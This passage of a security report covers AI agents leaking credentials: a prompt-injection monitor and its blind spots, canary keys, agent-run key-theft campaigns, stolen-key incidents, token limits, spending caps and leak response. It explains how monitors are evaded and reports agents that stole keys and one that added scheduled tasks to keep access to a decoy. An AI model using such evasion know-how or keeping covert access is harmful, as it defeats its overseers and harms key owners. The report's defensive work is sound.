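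The researchers tested the activation monitor on four small open models: the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The attacks came from four public prompt-injection benchmarks (TensorTrust, InjecAgent, BIPIA and AgentDojo), and the test attacks were kept separate from those used for training. They measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, which included legitimate requests to use tools.

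#### Reading the activations

The monitor records activations in the last quarter of the model's layers, at the end of the prompt, where they can reflect both the key and an instruction that comes after it. Activations at the key itself can't reflect a later instruction, because these models process text from left to right.

For each layer, the monitor measures how far the activations are from their average over 500 harmless prompts. In simplified form, the distance is

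d = √( Σ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² )

where zᵢ is one of the layer's numbers, μᵢ is its average on harmless prompts and σᵢ is its usual spread. A number that normally varies little therefore counts for more when it changes. A small neural network with 9,473 parameters turns the distances into a verdict before the model has produced a word.

On Qwen-7B, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.998. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, so guessing would give 0.5. The text-based alternatives were searching for exact strings, searching for similar strings, comparing meanings, and using LlamaGuard, a model that classifies unsafe text. They scored between 0.73 and 0.90, with false-alarm rates of 8% to 18%, compared with 1.5% for the activation monitor.

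#### Results on single messages

The table gives results for the mixed set of single-message attacks.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Filter on outgoing text | 55% | 8% |
| Search for canaries in the output | 30% | 0% |
| Canary search and incoming filter | 82% | 15% |
| Prototype without activations | 71% | 0.8% |
| Activation monitor alone | 88% | 1.5% |
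| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

The full prototype raises an alarm if any of its monitors does, so it detects more attacks than the activation monitor alone but raises more false alarms. It added 16 milliseconds to a response.

The activation monitor's detection rate varied between tests. Its F1 score in the Qwen-7B test was 0.990, so it must have caught at least about 98% of the attacks. On the mixed set it caught 88%. The tests also seem to count every prompt from an attack benchmark as an attack, even if the model would have refused it. An alarm may therefore show only that someone is asking for a credential, not that the model was about to reveal it.

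#### Adding up leakage across turns

The third monitor estimates how many bits of information about the secret each reply reveals. A trained scoring model compares the reply with the real secret context and 16 others. The better it can pick out the real one, the higher the estimate, up to log₂ 17 (about 4.09 bits) per turn. The monitor adds up these estimates and blocks the reply when the total reaches a budget, set at 10 bits in the main test. With that budget, it can't block anything before the third turn, so the prototype relies on the other monitors to catch a key revealed all at once.

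Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, with attacks in four to eight of the turns. The running total detected 90% of the conversations, LlamaGuard 12%, the canary search 6% and the exact-string search none. With only 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% figure is about 79% to 96%. The monitor blocked nothing by mistake, but every conversation contained attacks, so this is weak evidence of how often it would block ordinary users.

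The attacks it missed came mostly in conversations that ended before the total reached the limit. Starting a new conversation also resets the total. Chauhan and Revankar warn that the score tends to underestimate leakage, so a low total doesn't prove that a secret is safe.

They call their results preliminary and want others to replicate the high AUROC figures. The activation monitor needs access to the model's internal numbers, so it can't be used on many models that companies offer only as an online service. Nobody has tested whether a monitor trained on one model works on another. The prototype also doesn't cover credentials inside tool calls, which the paper calls a "severe structural blind spot". Agents use credentials mostly in tool calls, so text monitors would have to inspect those calls too. Copilot, for example, published Guan's file by committing it to a repository.

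### One million outputs and ten leaks

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent produces one million outputs, of which ten contain a real leak. A filter detects 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs:

- real leaks flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- harmless outputs flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Someone checking every alert would find one leak per 112 alerts. Catching all ten leaks instead of nine would add one real alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 500 false ones. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about network intrusion detection software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

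If a filter looks only for exact copies of registered keys, nearly every match is real, because a key of 40 random letters and digits will practically never appear in a text by chance. But the filter misses unregistered secrets and altered copies. The last row of the table assumes that six of the ten leaks were exact copies of registered keys.

| Filter | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
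|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Full prototype, 94% and 1.8% | 9 | 18,000 | 0.05% |
| Exact matching, six exact copies | 6 | Almost none | Almost 100% |

The rates in the prototype's row come from a test where attacks were common, but the row uses them for traffic where leaks are rare. The prototype's monitors could do better or worse on a particular company's traffic.

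Exact matching can still raise false alarms if a registered password is a short, common word. A match may also be harmless, for example when the owner has asked the agent to write the key into a configuration file.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. If the filter only masks a string, 1,000 mistakes in a million outputs may be tolerable. If it stops the agent, the same error rate is a bigger problem because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. With 300 independent calls and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is 26%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma on networks, where acting on every alert is expensive but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. An operator could let a broad filter mask text and reserve drastic responses, such as revoking a key, for exact matches.

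### What a canary can establish

A canary credential also produces few false alarms, since nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, by Bourke and Grzelak, describes such decoys as things "that set off alarms if you look at them funny". An operator can search the agent's output for the canary, which may stop the leak in time, or wait for the issuer to report that somebody has tried to use it.

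If each canary is stored in only one place, its use shows which place leaked. The software company Atlassian built a tool that records where each canary is and who owns it, so that one stored with an outside service can reveal a breach there. The Dragos experiment used the same principle to trace stolen prompts to hosting providers.

An alert from a canary doesn't show who took the key or whether a model was involved, because a thief could also have read a log or copied the file. It doesn't prove malice either. In Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), an author posting as peternovakdev describes an experiment with 75 live AWS keys in repositories that went from private to public. The busiest visitor reportedly only checked which account each key belonged to, as a security researcher might. An agent could also set off the alert itself if it found the canary and mistook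 it for a working key.

Silence proves even less, because a thief may take only the real key or keep the canary without trying it. Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for a thief who picks one credential at random from those the agent can see:

probability of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real credentials, k the number of canaries and β the probability that the detector misses a leaked canary. With one real key, nine canaries and a 1% miss rate, the probability of detection is 89%. If something in the context shows which key the database accepts, a thief can choose that key and the probability of detection falls towards zero. The canaries therefore have to look real, and the prototype generates them from the character patterns of genuine keys.

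Canaries work particularly well alongside a broker. If the broker holds all the real keys, m is zero and any credential the agent reveals from its context is a canary, so the operator learns about the attack without losing a real key.

### How quickly the operator has to revoke a key

An alert that arrives after a real key has leaked helps only if the operator revokes the key before the attacker achieves their goal. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that attackers used keys planted on GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, often before Amazon's alerts reached the owner. They took one to five days to use keys planted on several other sites. In the Codatus experiment, the earliest contact with a key came after six minutes, and most keys had their first contact after about eight.

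*Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that attackers tested most of the decoy keys they took from imitation AI servers in under 90 seconds, though the study lasted only five days and involved six operators. *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes intruders who went beyond testing, getting from an exposed key to full control of an account in under ten minutes.

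Owners usually take much longer to respond. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that more than 64% of the leaked secrets that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian says companies delay because replacing a secret could interrupt their services. GitHub reports some leaked keys to the companies that issued them, but an older version of GitHub's *About secret scanning* says each company decides whether to revoke the key.

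Software can revoke a key within seconds, but the operator has to trust the alert that triggers it. The broad filter in the example above would wrongly revoke keys about 1,000 times, each time stopping an agent or a service. An exact match or a canary is reliable enough to trigger revocation automatically. But a canary alert doesn't identify which real keys the thief has, so the operator should replace every key stored with the canary.

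A late alert can still limit the damage. The intruder in the METR case used a stolen key for three weeks, so an alert on the second day would have prevented most of that use. A canary beside the real key might have triggered such an alert if the intruder had taken and tried both.

### Whether filters give false assurance

Some security specialists object that an output filter acts too late. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, like Harang of Nvidia, treats any key in the context as already exposed. Auth0 sells login software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a filter can't recover a key that has already reached a careless hosting provider.

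Filters also fail against people who expect them. GitHub's scanner missed the four credentials in Guan's file. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls filtering incoming text "a cat-and-mouse game" in which attackers reword their requests and defenders tighten the rules until the system is unusable. Filtering outgoing text presents a similar problem.

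Noma Security's attack on an Agentic Workflow leaked private data through a public comment. A search for known keys doesn't detect private code, and a firewall that allows traffic to GitHub doesn't block comments posted there. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* argues that GitHub's layers of defence matter, but that excessive access can still cause harm.

Filtering can also make an agent less useful. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), filtering private relationships between pieces of information out of finished answers reduced disclosure but raised the average refusal rate across six systems from 10.4% to 13.3%. An exact search for a few keys should reduce usefulness much less, because it doesn't require judging what a sentence reveals.

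The objections apply more strongly to using a filter to stop a determined attacker than to using one to catch accidents, in which a script or a careless agent usually prints the key unchanged. Exact matching would catch many of these accidental leaks, takes little compute and rarely interferes with legitimate work, so an operator should install it for every secret the agent might encounter, including those that a broker holds.

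A filter is dangerous if it leads the operator to give the agent more access. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) avoids this by assuming that the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. It aims first to give agents no secrets at all, and also checks their output.

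## Limiting what a stolen key can do

A thief who has copied a key can use it without the agent, so refusals and output filters no longer help. The harm depends on what the key permits, when it expires and how soon its owner cancels it.

### Why attackers collect model keys

A stolen key for a commercial language model is worth money even to a thief with no interest in its owner, because the thief can resell access. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace, discovered by Pillar Security, that resold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price. At those discounts, the $600,000 of usage taken from METR would have sold for $240,000 to $360,000, though nobody has reported that the intruder sold any of it.

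Some attackers now use agents to find API keys. In *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents*, CJ Moses of Amazon describes criminal campaigns run on ARTEX, an open-source tool whose agents probe computer systems for weaknesses. In the most prominent campaign, the agents stole credentials for AI models. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, they looked for exposed AI applications, extracted their keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents ran on models accessed with keys from this pool, so each stolen key helped them find more. The operators told the agents to prefer companies' production sites to personal projects, and to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to.

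The targets included LiteLLM, the gateway for model requests, and Dify, a platform for building AI applications. A gateway often stores keys for several providers. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* says the ways in included known software flaws, default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and exposed configuration files. Microsoft (2026) found malicious code on a LiteLLM gateway that read the provider keys and the gateway's master key from its environment variables.

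ARTEX's developer has taken down the original code, but copies are still available, according to the security company Arete. Arete was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might be running the tool.

### What decoys reveal about victims

Amazon learned about the campaigns through MadPot, its worldwide network of decoys. Some decoys posed as services that give access to language models, and ARTEX agents sent them requests. The requests contained notes from attacks on other targets, probably because agents resend their history with each request. MadPot captured them between 3 October and 5 November 2026. Those dates only show when Amazon was receiving the records, though Cybernews treats them as the start and end of the campaign. The same Cybernews article cites an FBI alert that dates attackers' use of ARTEX to August or earlier.

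A decoy normally records only what attackers do to it, so it provides good evidence of their methods and speed but not of how many real systems they entered. The ARTEX records are more informative because they named hundreds of real targets. But an entry could describe a plan, a failed attempt or a theft, and an agent can report a success that never happened. Amazon couldn't verify every outcome and warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target on the list. Companies can therefore use the records to decide what to investigate, but not to count victims.

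An attacker's own statistics can also be wrong. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a dashboard on which the operator claimed 3,811 unique AWS keys. The same dashboard showed 17,700 total installations of the malware, fewer than the 95,700 it showed for the past 24 hours. NadMesh also treats any machine that returns no result after ten attempts as a suspected decoy and stops attacking it, so researchers who rely on simple decoys will see less of such attackers.

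Counts of attacks on decoys need similar care. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that MadPot, AWS's network of decoys, recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. A few automated attackers could account for much of that increase. The median time to the first attack is more useful to someone setting up a server. It fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, so a server left without a login until the next day may be attacked before the login is added.

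### How an intruder took 29 keys through Opik

In October 2026 an intruder stole 29 OpenAI and Anthropic keys from Comet, which makes Opik, a platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, from Comet's full statement, that these 29 keys were the company's own. Comet's announcement that "No customer data, accounts, or API keys were accessed" refers to customers' keys.

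Opik stores API keys for model providers so that it can have one model grade another's answers. The intruder used a key from an inactive user account without administrator rights to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces, and exploited a flaw in the model provider settings. Comet hasn't described the exact method, but its fix suggests that the intruder may have changed a provider's address without having to re-enter the saved key. Opik hides saved keys on screen, but it would have sent the key to the new address, which the intruder could have controlled. Opik now asks for the key again whenever the address changes, and restricts which addresses it will contact.

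Comet says that during this incident the flaw did not affect customers who run Opik themselves, although earlier open-source versions contained it. Brinsa points out that standard installations of the open-source version have no login by default. Anyone who can reach one can therefore edit its provider settings.

An AI provider alerted Comet to the unusual activity. Attackers also breached Braintrust, another platform for evaluating AI systems, and probably obtained customers' model keys. Customers noticed some of the misuse that followed. SecurityWeek reports that one customer was affected and three others saw suspicious spikes in usage.

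### The limits on a token, applied to one theft

An attack on LiteLLM's developers in October 2026 involved a token with almost no useful limits. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to a configuration file that the company accidentally published in May, which contained the master key to an internal platform for running agents. The company removed the file but didn't revoke the key. An attacker used the key to enter the platform and take a GitHub token, then released a version of LiteLLM containing malware that stole credentials. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

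The agents used the GitHub token to file pull requests. But it was the organisation owner's personal token and had access to every repository, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*.

| Limit | Harm it removes | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Operations the task doesn't need | Any operation the task does need |
| Permitted destination | Use at other services | Use at the named service |
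| Permitted origin | Use from the thief's own machine | Send requests through the owner's machine |
| Expiry | Use after the deadline | Act before the deadline |
| Separate identity for each agent | Use of the owner's or other agents' access | Use that agent's access |
| Binding to a client's private key | Use of a copied token alone | Steal the private key too, or make the client sign requests |

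#### Permissions and a separate identity

A token's permissions, often called scopes, determine which operations it allows. A narrower GitHub token would not have given the attacker owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's repositories, but it might not have stopped the attack altogether. The attacker then pushed commits that started workflows, which exposed more secrets. An agent that prepares pull requests may need permission to push a branch, and a workflow started from a repository's own branch can receive secrets. The maintainers would have had to restrict those workflows as well.

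Broad permissions can also let a breach spread from one company to another. iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* (2026) describes an agent-building platform, Context.ai, that had extensive access to the Google Workspace account of an employee at Vercel, a hosting company. When attackers broke into Context.ai, they gained initial access to Vercel.

OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications recommends that an agent act in the context of a particular user, with the minimum privileges needed. Its December 2025 list for agentic applications adds short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for each task. Giving each agent its own identity makes this practical, because the owner can then choose that agent's permissions, see its actions separately in the logs and revoke its access without stopping the others. If twenty agents share a key, revoking it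 stops them all, which gives the owner a reason to delay.

However, separate identities mean more accounts to manage. The inactive account at Comet was one of these, and nobody had removed its access. Each agent needs an owner who will delete its account when the work ends.

Restricting a model key's permissions does little to stop a thief from running models with it, because the agent needs the same permission. Restrictions can still keep the thief away from other resources. The intruder at METR could run only public models because METR used separate credentials for unreleased ones.

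#### Destination and origin

A token can specify which service may accept it, known as its audience. If an agent sends a calendar token to a malicious server, that server can't use it to open the owner's files, provided that the file service checks the audience. The malicious server can still use the token to access the calendar. A credential broker prevents this by refusing to send the token anywhere except the calendar service. Opik's fix similarly stops a saved key from being sent to a new address when the address is changed.

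Some services also let the owner specify which internet addresses may use a token. Columbus Post describes an incident Cloudflare investigated, in which attackers had an account-level token with no address restriction or rate limit. They made about 400 requests for database copies in an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded. An address restriction might have forced METR's intruder to send every request through the researcher's server, where he had SSH access. Stopping that server would then have ended the misuse before anyone revoked the key.

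#### Expiry

Expiry is the only limit in the table that eventually makes a stolen key useless even if nobody notices the theft. LiteLLM published its master key on 27 May, and the attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. A key with a 90-day lifetime would have expired by late August.

An earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March 2026, is an even stronger argument for making keys expire. The thieves collected cloud and model-provider keys from thousands of companies' automated software builds. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that many of the stolen files don't identify an owner, so researchers can't warn the people affected. Those people may never learn that they should revoke their keys. In 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), the researcher Kevin Beaumont says some keys still worked nearly five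 months after the theft.

A short token lifetime doesn't help much against a fast attacker. In MadPot's December study, an apparently autonomous agent found fake cloud credentials on a decoy, tested them within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. At that rate, an attacker with a five-minute token could perform about 37 actions, and the token's permissions would determine whether any of them did serious damage.

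### Binding a token to a key held by the client

With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a copied token isn't enough to gain access. The internet standard RFC 9449 (2023) defines DPoP for OAuth, the system many services use to issue access tokens.

1. The client, which is the program that will use the token, creates a private key and a matching public key. It can sign messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures.
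2. The client asks the authorization server for a token and includes a signed proof with its public key. The server issues a token that contains a fingerprint of that public key.
3. For each request to a service, the client signs a new proof. The proof states the request's method, its web address and the time, and includes a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the signature, compares the proof with the request and confirms that the public key matches the fingerprint in the token. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

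A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the proof. If he also copies an old proof, it works only for the same method and address, and only for a short time. The service can also record used identifiers or supply a fresh value that the client must include, which makes copied proofs harder to reuse.

DPoP would protect against many of the leaks in agent skills, where a script prints a token. It wouldn't protect against an intruder who can also read the private key. An agent with a shell may be able to read both if they are in the same folder, so the private key should be kept in hardware that won't export it, or in a separate program. A hijacked agent might still get that program to sign its requests. DPoP also doesn't sign the body of a request, so it can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains secrets.

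The service receiving the token must support DPoP. An owner can't add DPoP to an ordinary API key, so they would have to rely on the other limits or keep the key in a broker.

### One delegation from a user to an agent

An agent that acts for several people shouldn't need a permanent key with all their permissions. Another OAuth standard, RFC 8693 (2020), describes token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another that suits the next task. The standard leaves the authorization server to decide how much access the new token gives.

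Suppose Priya asks her company's assistant to summarise the open bug reports. The assistant's trusted server holds a token from her login that is valid for the next hour and can be used to read and edit bug reports and read her calendar. An agent called `triage-agent` will do the work.

1. The trusted server sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token represents Priya, whose access the agent will use. The actor token represents `triage-agent`.
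2. It asks for a new token that can only read bug reports and only at the company's issue tracker.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and its own rules about whether this agent may act for Priya. It issues a token valid for five minutes.
4. The agent, or a broker acting for it, presents the new token to the issue tracker. The tracker checks it and returns the reports that Priya is allowed to read.
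5. The tracker records that `triage-agent` made the request on Priya's behalf.

In simplified form, the new token contains:

```
subject:   priya
actor:     triage-agent
audience:  issue-tracker
scope:     read bug reports
expires:   5 minutes after issue
```

If a planted instruction in a bug report makes the agent reveal this token, a thief can read Priya's bug reports for up to five minutes, but can't edit them or open her calendar. If the token is bound with DPoP, the thief also needs the private key to use it.

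This works only if the agent never receives Priya's original token. If the agent performed the exchange itself, it would hold that broader token, and an attacker could steal it instead.

The actor entry is important for investigating a leak because without it the tracker can't distinguish Priya's requests from the agent's. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Priya. If `triage-agent` passes work to another agent, a further exchange can record both agents, but the service should base its access decision only on Priya and the agent now making the request.

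David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre passes on the rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Token exchange can also help an operator follow this rule. Before the agent opens a stranger's bug report, for example, the trusted server could replace the agent's token with one that can read only public reports. The server has to make the change by a fixed rule, because the agent may not recognise that the report contains an attack.

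### The refresh token beside the access token

The main objection to short-lived tokens is that many programs also store a refresh token, which they use to get a new access token when the old one expires. A thief who takes both can keep renewing access. The Google Workspace skill that Chen and colleagues examined printed both tokens.

The objection is right about programs that keep the two tokens together. Several measures can avoid the problem:

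- A broker or trusted server can keep the refresh token and give the agent only access tokens.
- The authorization server can bind the refresh token to the client's private key, so a copy alone is useless.
- It can replace the refresh token each time somebody uses it. If the old one appears again, the server knows that two parties have had it and can cancel both parties' access.
- For a task that lasts a few minutes, it can issue no refresh token at all. RFC 8693 says this is typical when a program exchanges one temporary token for another.

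Replacing refresh tokens is less reliable for an agent that runs rarely. If a thief uses the token first, the server detects the theft only when the real agent tries to use its old copy, which could be weeks later. Requiring the user to sign in again a fixed time after the original login limits this delay.

Long-running agents still need a lasting credential, but it can be kept somewhere safer than the place where the agent runs commands. After it was breached, the software-testing company Cypress told customers to replace any long-lived access tokens in the URLs their automated builds used to download code. Those URLs can easily end up in logs, and the tokens may still work long after the build has finished.

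### What a spending cap would have saved METR

METR's intruder used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, or about $28,600 a day. With a hard cap of $1,000 a day, the loss over the same 21 days would have been at most $21,000:

- without a cap: $600,000 / 21 days ≈ $28,600 a day
- with the cap: $1,000 × 21 days = $21,000
- share of the loss prevented: $579,000 / $600,000 = 96.5%

METR couldn't have done this in March, because keys of this kind had no spending limits. A cap of $1,000 might also have been too low for its evaluations. A cap of $10,000 a day would have limited the loss to $210,000. METR could have kept a low cap most of the time and raised it for large evaluations, or given each project its own key and total budget.

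A daily spending cap may also help to reveal the theft, because the owner's requests fail once an intruder has used it up. At METR, these failures might have been easy to miss among the spurious errors about limits. A separate message that the key had reached its spending cap would have been clearer.

Alerts alone are less effective, because an owner who is asleep when one arrives depends on the provider to intervene. After attackers accessed an old system of OpenCode Console, a service where teams store model keys, developers reported alerts and unauthorised charges on their OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accounts. UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users* reports charges of hundreds of dollars for some and over $1,000 for several. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI said it was returning credits used in the attack.

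The security company Safeguard advised OpenCode's users to create keys specific to a project or workspace, restrict them to the APIs they need, and set spending limits and alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reproduces this advice for customers of all three providers. These controls may work differently across accounts. A "budget" may block further requests or only send an email, and delays in counting usage can let spending exceed the limit. An owner can test this by setting a very low limit on a spare key and exceeding it. If a provider's keys have no expiry date, the owner can replace them on a schedule.

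Willison (2026) called for "default hard budget caps on pretty much everything" in the title of an October post. Default caps would protect people who never open the settings page. They would also interrupt some legitimate work, but an owner can raise a cap in minutes, whereas recovering money from a thief may be impossible. A cap doesn't limit other harm, because a thief can read a confidential file or delete a database while spending almost nothing.

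### What to do after a leak

#### Revoke the key

The owner should first revoke the stolen key, because it still works after being removed from a public page or deleted with a chat. In May, LiteLLM's developers removed a file containing their master key and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, and an attacker later used it. Safeguard recommends testing each old key after revocation to confirm that the provider rejects it, which would have revealed the omission in May.

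The owner of a stolen key has to revoke it at the service that issued it. After a breach, Composio, which connects agents to other applications, deleted the API keys it had issued before a cut-off time (Composio, 2026). But it couldn't cancel keys that customers had obtained from other services and pasted into Composio. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* told users to revoke each of those keys at the service that issued it and create a new one.

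For an OAuth login, the owner should cancel the refresh token or the whole authorisation. If they cancel only the access token, a thief who has the refresh token can use it to get another. Some services check access tokens without contacting the authorisation server, so a cancelled token may still work there until it expires, which is another reason to keep access tokens short-lived.

#### Rotate the credentials

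Rotation means replacing a credential and updating every program that uses it. The replacement should have narrower permissions and a shorter lifetime if the old one had more access than it needed. The owner should also replace any other secrets stored in the same place, as METR did with every credential on the researcher's server.

In Safeguard's checklist, the owner creates the replacement key before revoking the old one, to avoid interrupting a service. This order is reasonable for a planned rotation, or if the owner can switch over within minutes. But if a thief may already have the key, it is dangerous to wait until every program has been updated before revoking it. Wiz found that somebody was testing AWS credentials stolen through LiteLLM about four and a half hours after the malicious release. A short outage will usually do less harm than leaving the key active, though a hospital or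 a payment system may need a replacement ready before it can switch off the old key.

#### Review how the thief used it

The owner should examine usage from the earliest time the key could have leaked, which may be months before anyone noticed. Unfamiliar models, unusual addresses and sudden charges are signs of misuse, but their absence doesn't mean the key is safe, because a thief can keep it for later or use it too little to attract attention.

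An attacker may also delete the evidence. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker used one engineer's account to delete workflow records, which limited what investigators could see. Logs therefore need to go to a separate system that can't be changed with the agent's credentials. They should record which key was used for each request without storing the key itself.

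#### Look for another way in

Revoking a key doesn't remove access the thief created while the key worked. METR's intruder added an SSH key, and LiteLLM's developers found an unexpected user account with an innocuous name in their internal deployment. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the agent that tested the fake credentials set up scheduled tasks on Amazon's decoy to keep its access. The owner should look for new accounts, API keys, SSH keys, connected applications and scheduled tasks, including any the intruder created through a different service.

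If the thief may have controlled the machine, the owner has to do this search before putting replacement keys on it, or the thief can read those too. Stopping the server and copying its disk, as METR did, keeps the evidence and prevents the thief from using the machine again. An owner who can't tell what the thief changed should rebuild the machine from a trusted copy and install the new keys there.
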